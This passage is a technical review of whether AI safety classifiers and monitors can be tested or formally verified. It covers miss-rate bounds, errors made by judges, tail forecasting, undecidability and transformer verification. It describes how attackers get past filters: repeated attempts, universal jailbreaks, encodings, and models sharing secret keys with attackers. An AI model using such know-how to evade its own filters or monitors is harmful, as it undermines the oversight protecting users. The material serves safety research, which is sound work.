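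*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the games to several provers and verifiers. In one arrangement, two provers compete and a verifier judges between them. For a safety classifier, one prover could defend an output while the other looked for a reason to block it. This could help a weak verifier detect a violation it would otherwise miss. But the training still needs correct verdicts. If those verdicts came from the bank's policy, a prover that objected to revealing a customer's cancer diagnosis would lose, and training would discourage it from raising that objection again.

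## How low an error rate can testing establish?

To estimate a classifier's miss rate, testers have to draw violations at random from a collection they can describe and count how many the classifier allows. They can't use texts from an adversarial generator for this. If the classifier allows none of the violations, testers still have to work out how high the miss rate could be.

Suppose the classifier misses a proportion p of the violations in the collection. It catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

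(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If a classifier catches all 100 violations in a test, testers can claim a miss rate below 2.95%. If it catches all 3,000, they can claim one below 0.1%, and to claim one below one in a million they need about 3 million violations without a miss. The 95% confidence level means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, a test with no misses would occur less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular classifier's miss rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

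A similar calculation works when there are a few misses. Redwood's injury classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary data, or 0.08%, and the corresponding upper limit is about 0.26%.

The test items also have to be independent. Suppose developers turn 100 requests into 3,000 items by paraphrasing each one thirty times. If the classifier treats all thirty versions of a request alike, a test with no errors supports an upper bound of 2.95% on the error rate, the same as for 100 items. The classifier's results usually vary somewhat across paraphrases, so the right bound lies at an unknown point between 2.95% and the 0.1% that 3,000 independent items would support.

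### Where the violations come from

Natural violations are hard to collect. If one exchange in 100,000 contains a violation, testers have to label about 300 million exchanges to find 3,000. At a minute each, that is 5 million hours, or roughly 2,500 years of full-time work. Labelling only the exchanges the classifier flagged would take less time, but it would leave out the violations the classifier missed. A judge could search the exchanges first, but if it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will return about 3 million of them along with the violations. The test will also leave out any violation the judge misses.

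So developers write violations themselves or have a model generate them. The bound then holds only for the distribution the synthetic texts came from. Suppose 98% of real violations resemble the synthetic ones, and the classifier misses 0.1% of these. The other 2% take a form the generator never produced, and the classifier misses half of them. The real miss rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the bound. Testing on 3 million synthetic items instead of 3,000 wouldn't reveal the problem, since none of them would take the missing form.

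### What aircraft engineers concluded

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether testing could establish the low failure rates required of safety-critical software. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the formula used above. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

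Testing a program and fixing its faults also takes too long to reach very low error rates. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Retraining a classifier on its misses probably follows a similar pattern, because testers tend to find the common misses first and need longer to find each later one.

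A classifier is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because violations reach it rarely in use but developers can run synthetic ones through it very fast. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for such a system. By their arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. But they point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, and for a classifier this takes more work than running the tests.

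Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. If she had no prior information and has seen t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so she should give even odds on another t₀ hours. By the same formula, a classifier that has caught 3,000 violations in a row has about an even chance of catching all of the next 3,000, and a one in ten chance of catching all of the next 27,000.

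Engineers usually have prior information, such as a careful design process or the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but think such information rarely justifies enough confidence. In one of their examples, an observer wants to be able to expect a million hours before the first failure but can test for only a thousand, so she must already believe in the million-hour figure before she starts testing.

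Conservative Bayesian methods make prior evidence easier to use because the assessor doesn't have to specify all her prior beliefs. She might say only that she is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If the target is 0.1%, the method assigns the remaining 10% to the least favourable case, a miss rate just above 0.1%. She then needs about 750 items without a miss to become 95% confident that the classifier meets the target, compared with 3,000 under the zero-miss bound. If her prior confidence is only 50%, she needs nearly 3,000, so the prior hardly helps.

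Even a 90% probability of success is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). An assessor would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%, and she would have to argue that the new classifier resembles the previous eight. For a target error rate of one in a million, she would still need about 750,000 test items without an error.

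According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its safety level SIL 4. Yet according to another part of the standard, demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### When the judge errs more often than the classifier

This section has so far assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose a developer has a judge reread 100,000 texts that a classifier passed, of which 100 (0.1%) are violations the classifier missed. The judge correctly reports 95% of the misses, or 95 texts, and wrongly reports 1% of the 99,900 harmless texts, or 999. The observed miss rate is therefore about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the 1,094 reported misses are the judge's own mistakes. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have a miss rate of 1%,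 so the developer could not use this judge to directly measure a rate much below that.

If the developer knows how often the judge errs, she can correct the figure. Let q be the observed rate, s the share of misses that the judge detects, and f the share of correct verdicts that it wrongly reports as misses. The true rate is

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

which here gives (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But the answer depends heavily on f. If the developer believes f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If she believes it is 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about a million harmless texts. Those texts would also have to resemble the ones in the test, because judges' error rates change with the style and subject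 of what they read.

Having people check only the texts that the judge reported takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,094 texts and confirm 95 misses, and dividing by 0.95 recovers the 100. This removes the false reports, but the estimate still depends on s. If the judge and the classifier share a blind spot, s may be 95% for most misses and close to zero for those in the blind spot, and checking the reported texts won't reveal the misses that the judge didn't report.

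### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The zero-miss bound uses only whether each item passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each item by measuring how close it came to failing. They studied models' answers, not classifiers. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every trial may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

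The method converts each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. It then fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to forecast the worst query in a larger deployment. If the relationship stays linear, the worst query's −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of e⁻²⁰ (about 2 in a billion) and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000). The forecast is then e⁻⁵ (0.7%) for 10,000 queries and about 8% for 100,000.

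Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of harmful output for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples.

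In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to undo the change. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. It estimates the probability that a judge calls an answer harmful, so the judge's errors affect the estimate.

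A judge's errors matter more as the behaviour it looks for gets rarer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each. For 74% of the requests, the judge called at least one of Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful, compared with 1.6% when the model answered each request once. They take this as evidence that many requests occasionally get a harmful answer. But a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one flag for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* human raters overruled most of StrongREJECT's flags, though those were on answers to jailbreak attacks. Some of the 74% may well be judge error.

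The developer of a classifier could try the same kind of forecast with the classifier's score, using how close the caught violations came to falling below the threshold. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that such a forecast assumes that the extreme scores continue along the straight line and that the test includes the kinds of input that score worst in deployment. They checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

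A better curve wouldn't solve the second problem. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They therefore propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In that experiment, the training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The training needs a safeguard against making the model worse. Without one, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

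*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical estimates as certificates. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and a tool called RoMA would compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate. RoMA changes an input at random many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It assumes that these values follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary, so it can estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of a tail of the distribution that nobody has observed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, for example when language models are given text with random typing errors. RoMA also excludes deliberate attacks by design, so a certificate would cover only accidental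 failures.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a classifier's threshold so that the miss rate meets a target α. The developer collects n labelled violations that she didn't use in training, and counts how many the classifier would miss at each threshold. She then picks the most permissive threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 violations and a target of 1%, she can accept up to nine misses. The chance that the next violation gets through is then at most 1%, provided that it is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that all 1,000 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new violation is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, and it gets through only if its score is one of the ten lowest. Tied scores need a little care. This holds for any distribution of scores and any classifier, although a poor classifier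 may need a threshold that blocks almost everything.

For a target of 0.1%, 999 violations with no misses are enough, a third of what the zero-miss bound requires, but the guarantee is weaker. It averages over the sets of violations the developer might have collected, so a threshold based on an unlucky set can have a higher miss rate. It also averages over all kinds of violation, so a classifier can meet a 1% target while missing every example of a kind that makes up 1% of the total. And it depends on exchangeability, which fails once users send violations unlike the collected ones, as attackers do deliberately.

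### Attackers and averages

An attacker who learns nothing from failure can still succeed by repetition. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting through, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a miss rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. By the same calculation, 3,000 tests with no misses can't rule out a miss rate just under 0.1%, and at that rate someone making 3,000 similar attempts would very probably get through. Attackers who learn from failure need far fewer attempts, as Redwood's contractors showed with their editing tool.

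Amer and colleagues give a simple bound on the resulting loss. Let α now stand for the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ for the probability that the adversary obtains a forbidden output that the classifier passes, and λ for the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use produces a negative loss, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

whatever the average error rate. Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds 20% of the time and causes at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $2 per use, or $2 million a day for a service with a million daily uses. If the developer then halves the miss rate on ordinary violations but leaves the attacker's favourite trick working, σ stays at 20% and the bound doesn't move. Banning suspicious accounts could lower α, and limiting repeated attempts could lower σ, even if the classifier stayed the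 same.

The bound is only as reliable as its three numbers, which Amer and colleagues assume rather than derive. Developers can estimate σ by counting attackers instead of texts. About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's prototype classifier, and none found a universal jailbreak. If they worked independently and resembled future attackers, the zero-miss formula gives a success rate below 1.6% per attacker, at 95% confidence. Up to 16 of every 1,000 similar attackers could still succeed. The estimate sets no limit for attackers with more skill, more time or better tools, so Amer and colleagues recommend specifying both the adversary and the distribution of use when stating a tolerated error rate.

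## Can any general procedure decide whether a classifier is sound?

Testing always leaves some texts untried, but a proof could cover them all. Ideally, a program would take a classifier's code and a policy and always prove either that the classifier passes some forbidden text or that it passes none. Such programs exist for simple enough classifiers and policies. No program can do this for every classifier, even if the policy bans only a single phrase.

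### Checking every text at once

A finite automaton is the simplest kind of classifier. It reads a text one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, which are its only memory. Each symbol moves it to a state, and the state it ends in determines the verdict. Computer scientists call the sets of texts that finite automata can recognize "regular languages".

Suppose texts contain only the letters a and b, and the policy forbids any that contain bb. A policy automaton needs three states: clear, just read b, and seen bb, which it never leaves. The developer's classifier mistakenly splits the text into pairs of letters and blocks it only if one of the pairs is bb. It needs four states: between pairs, after a first letter a, after a first letter b, and blocked.

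A program can check the classifier by running both automata together and recording their pair of states. The classifier is unsound if some text leads to a pair in which the classifier would pass the text and the policy forbids it. There are only 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, so the search has to end. Here it finds a problem after three letters:

| Letters read | Classifier | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | between blocks (pass) | clear (permitted) |
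| a | after an a (pass) | clear (permitted) |
| ab | between blocks (pass) | just read b (permitted) |
| abb | after a b (pass) | seen bb (forbidden) |

The text abb gets through because the two b's fall in different blocks. If the developer fixes this by comparing each letter with the one before it, the classifier and the policy automaton are always in corresponding states, so only three pairs are reachable. The classifier passes no forbidden text in any of them. Checking three pairs therefore proves the classifier sound for infinitely many texts. The pairs form an automaton for A ∩ F, where A is the accepted language and F is the set of forbidden texts, and the program tests whether that automaton accepts any text. The same search finds overblocking if it looks for pairs in which the classifier blocks a permitted text.

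### Adding a stack

Finite automata can't check that brackets are correctly nested, because the nesting can go deeper than a fixed number of states can count. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols where it can read only the top one. Pushdown automata recognize the context-free languages, which people usually describe with grammars. Deterministic pushdown automata, which never have a choice of moves, recognize only some of these languages.

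A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case and always finishes. With stacks, whether soundness and exactness are decidable depends on the kind of classifier and the kind of policy:

| Classifier | Policy | Is it sound? | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Finite automaton | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free grammar | Finite automaton | Decidable | Undecidable |
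| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Deterministic pushdown automaton | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Context-free grammar | Context-free grammar | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If only the classifier has a stack, the combined machine is another pushdown automaton, and a program can tell whether it accepts anything. If both have stacks, the combined machine has two, which makes it as powerful as a general computer. A text can record every step of a program's run, and one pushdown automaton can check the odd-numbered steps while another checks the even-numbered ones. Any text that both accept is a correct record of a run that ends, so a procedure that could decide whether two pushdown automata accept any text in common could also decide whether a program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program, which is called the undecidability of the halting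 problem.

Checking whether a classifier is exact means checking whether two languages are equal. Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir proved in 1961 that no program can decide this for context-free grammars. For deterministic pushdown automata, the question stayed open for about thirty years, until Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable in 1997. A program can therefore always determine whether a classifier is exact when these automata are used. But if the classifier isn't exact, no program can determine in every case whether it misses violations or only overblocks.

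Researchers in language-theoretic security apply these results to programs that receive data from untrusted sources. Many attacks use input that the program's designers didn't expect, or that two programs interpret differently. The researchers therefore recommend defining valid input with a regular or deterministic context-free grammar, and checking all input against it before the program acts on any of it. Developers could do this for an AI agent's tool calls, since people design their format. Doing the same for harmful explanations in English would be much harder, because no known grammar separates them from harmless ones.

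### Policies that no classifier can enforce exactly

Amer and colleagues, in a preprint, allow a classifier to be any program that always gives a verdict. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact classifier exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can tell for every text whether the policy forbids it. The proof is short because an exact classifier is itself such a program. (If its verdicts also depend on the prompt, the program first searches for a prompt that can produce the text.)

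For an undecidable policy, every classifier gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If one made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an exact classifier. A sound classifier for such a policy therefore has to block infinitely many permitted texts. Letting the classifier toss coins doesn't help, because it will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

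Many policies about computer code are undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues, who define a program's behaviour by the inputs it accepts, apply the theorem to a company that permits some behaviours and forbids others. The set of permitted programs is undecidable, so no filter that reads programs can enforce this policy exactly. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions a program performs, since a program can wipe a disk without ever returning a result. Policies that don't concern programs can also be undecidable, such as one that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one.

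The implications for messages to people are less clear. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if it forbids messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action, provided the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this isn't a theorem about persuasion. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, go further and call a chatbot that leads a person to commit a crime "mathematically analogous" to a program passed to an interpreter, and therefore impossible to verify. Amer and colleagues' caution seems right, because the proof needs a recipient who would follow a program for billions of steps without a mistake, and no person would do that.

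None of these theorems sets a minimum for a classifier's average error. Suppose a finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A classifier that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a classifier exists for every policy and every level of error above zero. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct this classifier for every collection.

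### A banned phrase is enough

Amer and colleagues prove that no program can check every classifier against a policy that forbids infinitely many texts. This holds even for a policy simple enough for a finite automaton to enforce exactly, such as a ban on the phrase "open sesame", because infinitely many texts contain that phrase.

The proof turns any program M into a classifier:

1. Given a text, the classifier runs M for as many steps as the text has symbols. If M has halted by then, the classifier passes the text. Otherwise it blocks it.
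2. The classifier always reaches a verdict, because it runs M for a limited number of steps.
3. If M never halts, the classifier blocks every text, so it is sound.
4. If M halts after s steps, the classifier passes every text of s or more symbols. Some of those contain "open sesame", so it is unsound.

The classifier is therefore sound exactly when M never halts. A program that could decide soundness from a classifier's code could be used to solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

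The difficulty comes entirely from the classifier's code. If M halts after 10 million steps, the classifier catches every violation shorter than 10 million symbols, so no realistic test would find the fault. The proof does require the policy to forbid infinitely many texts, because a program could check a finite list by running the classifier on each text.

A general procedure has to be right about every classifier, so one contrived family is enough to show that none exists, even though no developer would build a classifier like this. Developers need a proof only for the classifier they use, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. The fixed two-letter classifier is provably sound, as is any classifier that plainly blocks everything. Similarly, Amer and colleagues point out that engineers have proved that a particular operating-system kernel meets its specification, although no program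 can check every possible kernel.

### What a correct certifier has to miss

For a decidable policy, a program can confirm that a classifier is unsound by trying every text in order of length until the classifier passes a forbidden one. This search eventually succeeds if the classifier is unsound, and never ends if it is sound. No program can similarly confirm every sound classifier. If one could, running it alongside the search would decide soundness for any classifier, since one of the two would always finish, and no program can decide soundness in general. A certifier that never approves an unsound classifier must therefore fail to approve some sound ones.

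Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for AI agents that run programs as tools. They call an agent unsafe if it ever asks to run a program in a given dangerous class, which includes every program that behaves like one of its members. For any certifier that never approves an unsafe agent, they construct a safe agent that it never approves. At each step, this agent runs the certifier on its own code for longer than before. If the certifier approves within that time, the agent requests a dangerous program, and otherwise it requests a harmless one. Approval would therefore make the agent unsafe, so the certifier never approves it, and the agent is safe because it requests only harmless programs.

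The same construction works for classifiers. Given a text, the classifier runs the certifier on the classifier's own code for as many steps as the text has symbols, and passes the text only if the certifier has approved the code by then. A certifier that is never wrong can't approve this classifier, so the classifier blocks every text. But the certifier could easily approve another classifier whose only instruction is "block". Both classifiers block every text, so a certifier's verdict can depend on how a developer wrote the code as well as on what it does.

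Franco and Gershenson's title therefore claims more than they prove. Every correct certifier misses some safe agents, but that doesn't make any particular agent impossible to verify. Developers can design an agent or a classifier with a certifier in mind and reject designs that it can't verify. How much they lose by doing this depends on how well the verifiable designs perform, which these theorems don't address.

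### Waiting for the action

Suppose an AI agent writes a program that will have access to a company's database, and the policy forbids deleting customer records. By Rice's theorem, no classifier can correctly determine from the code, for every such program, whether it will delete any. A monitor placed between the program and the database doesn't need to predict what the program will do later, because it checks each request as it arrives and stops the program if the request is a deletion.

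Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences of actions is decidable. The theorem covers policies under which later actions can't undo a violation. For a ban on named actions, the set is decidable because a program can check a sequence for the listed actions. As before, the monitor must see every action and be able to stop it.

This advantage disappears if the forbidden action is delivering a text. A monitor that enforces a rule against sending harmful programs has to judge each program before it goes out, just as a classifier would. If the policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly.

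Franco and Gershenson describe a similar problem with lists of approved tools. If the list includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, a dangerous program can reach the computer as input to an approved tool. A monitor that checks only the tool's name would allow it, but one that checks the resulting database requests could still stop the deletion.

### Real texts have a maximum length

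Real systems limit the length of their inputs and outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A policy can forbid only finitely many texts up to a fixed length, and a program could in principle store them all, so an exact classifier exists for every policy. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right classifier for every length limit.

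Soundness is also decidable if a program can tell which texts are forbidden, because the program can then try every text on the classifier. But if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or word pieces, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. A machine that had checked a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument that does apply to texts of limited length. They assume that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it, and that the classifier has no information about which codes the recipient knows. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the first into the second, so every output might be forbidden. Under these assumptions, the only consistent policies permit everything or nothing.

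This result proves less than it seems to. A code that turned "good morning" into a long poison recipe would have to contain most of the recipe, so the recipient would already have it. Simple general-purpose ciphers usually produce gibberish, which a classifier could block. Amer and colleagues explain that the result doesn't contradict their theorem about limited lengths, because their policy is a fixed set of texts and doesn't depend on what the recipient can decode.

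A tester who can see only a classifier's verdicts must try every possible text in the worst case, since any untried text might be one the classifier wrongly allows. Franco and Gershenson prove a comparable result for agents. If an agent's memory holds L entries, each with B + 1 possible values, a verifier that can only query the agent needs at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 observations to be right about every agent. With ten entries and ten possible values for each, that is just over 10 billion. Reading the agent's code can help, but not always. Franco and Gershenson also prove that the problem can be PSPACE-complete even for a single known agent, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly.

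### Asking what a transformer accepts

Many trained text classifiers are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a program can determine if a given transformer accepts any text at all. Checking soundness often involves answering this question. For example, suppose a classifier should pass a message only if every key is followed by a value. The classifier is unsound if it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

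The answer depends on the precision of the transformer's arithmetic. Sälzer and colleagues prove the question undecidable for an idealized transformer with unlimited numerical precision. It remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the question becomes decidable. Such a network can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so it's possible to cut a stretch out of any long enough accepted text without changing the verdict. If the network accepts any text at all, it therefore accepts one below a certain length, and a program only has to search up to that length. For one realistic class of transformers, that length is at most exponential in the network's size.

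Limiting the length of the texts also makes the question decidable. But Sälzer and colleagues prove that it remains hard in the worst case, both with a length limit and, for some transformers, with a fixed number of bits. Their proofs of undecidability and hardness use "hardmax" attention, which counts only the highest-scoring positions in a text. Practical transformers usually use a smoother version called softmax, and Sälzer and colleagues say it's unclear whether the results hold for it.

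*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that later work has shown verification to be undecidable for softmax transformers too, if their precision is finite but unbounded. The paper's own theorems concern transformers that attend to one position at a time. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions no algorithm can always do it in less than doubly exponential time. Both problems take only polynomial time for deterministic finite automata.

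The reason is that a small transformer can make the same decisions as an enormous automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family of transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. If such a transformer were a classifier, it would block every text that anyone could write down, and its first mistake could be on a text far too long to test.

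These are worst cases, and the transformers in the proof have parts designed to count to huge numbers. Training probably doesn't produce anything similar, although no theorem rules it out. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't count this way and so might be easier to verify. They show that the problem is in a lower complexity class for one restricted form of attention. Experiments are needed to show how well verification tools work on real trained classifiers.

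### Filters that would take too long to run

Even if an exact classifier exists, it might take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025; ICLR 2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that for some model and some source of harmful prompts, no efficient filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. They require a useful filter to pass nearly all of a large supply of innocent prompts, and such a filter would therefore have to pass nearly all the harmful ones too.

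Each result depends on a cryptographic assumption, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved:

| What the filter reads | Filters ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any that run significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts, when the model and attacker share a secret key | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
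| Outputs, under a specially constructed standard of harm | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, which using many computers at once can't speed up. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

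The first result is the most relevant to practice, because companies want their filters to use much less compute than the models they protect. The results that rule out every polynomial-time prompt filter apply only when the model cooperates with the attacker. The result on outputs depends on a standard of harm chosen for the proof, so it doesn't show that any particular written policy is hard to enforce.

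Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in contrived ways. They reply that security flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to take this kind of weakness seriously, but it doesn't show that existing models have it. They also conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but they prove only that some models defeat such filters.

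Their filters don't have full access to the model's architecture and weights while in use, but Anthropic's probe and some of OpenAI's classifiers read the guarded model's internal activity. The first result doesn't directly cover such classifiers, because it relies on the filter having less computing time than the model. A classifier that reads the model's intermediate results benefits from that computation without repeating it.

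## What has formal verification shown about a trained safety classifier?

Formal verification has shown very little about trained safety classifiers so far. Verifiers have proved properties of some trained neural networks, but there appears to be no published proof that covers a whole safety classifier, from input text to verdict. Kezins and colleagues came closest by checking the final layer of three toxicity classifiers, and they reported safety holes in all three. Running those classifiers on the researchers' own examples also reveals misses, so it isn't obvious what the proofs add.

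### Points that no text produces

A verifier usually starts from one input and tries to prove that small changes to it can't alter the verdict. An image classifier's input is a list of pixel brightnesses, and the verifier considers every version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some amount ε. Each version is also an image, and if ε is small, a person would see no difference from the original.

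A text classifier converts each word or sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because a vocabulary is finite, nearly every small change to a word's embedding produces numbers that match no word. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the "embedding gap". A verifier may prove that a classifier classifies correctly everywhere within ε of a sentence's embedding, even though that region contains no other sentence. A larger region contains more sentences, but the proof is more likely to fail.

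A larger region can also include sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues studied a chatbot that has to recognize when someone asks whether it is human. One such question was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot. If a region contains both sentences, a proof that the classifier gives the whole region the same label also proves that it misclassifies one of them.

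Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around the embeddings of a sentence and its rephrasings. These boxes were easier to verify than regions of radius ε, and they captured more unseen sentences with the same meaning. However, the verified network had only about 10,000 parameters, and its input came from a separate, unverified embedding model.

### Bounds that widen with depth

A verifier can't try every point in a region, so for each layer of the network it computes a range that is certain to contain the layer's output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how these ranges become too wide. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds them. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that records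 only ranges computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, then adds the two ranges to get −4 to 4.

That range is correct but twice as wide as it needs to be, and later layers multiply the excess. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used such ranges in parts of some image classifiers, which shifted the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

More careful verifiers record how each value depends on the original input, which gives the exact answer in the small example. But they still have to approximate a transformer's attention, where the network multiplies quantities that both vary with the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much precision this loses on classifiers that judge whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. They allowed every number in one word's embedding to change by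 up to ε, then compared the largest ε they could certify with the smallest ε that reaches a real word that changes the verdict. On average, the certified ε was 27% of the other value for a transformer with one layer, 8% with two and 3% with three. The true safe distance lies between the two values, so the certified ε may be closer to it than these percentages suggest. Shi and colleagues didn't attempt BERT, a widely used language model with at least 12 layers, because it was too hard to verify tightly.

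When a verifier fails to certify a region, either the network makes a mistake there or the verifier's bounds are too wide. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call the second case a false alarm and describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. They tested their tighter bounds on small sentiment classifiers and on TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

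*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the tightest bound possible for a verifier that knows only a separate range for each attention score. On synthetic attention problems, this bound certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32. At 32 tokens, the average case stayed on the correct side of the boundary even under the strongest attacks found, so loose bounds probably explain many of the failures to certify.

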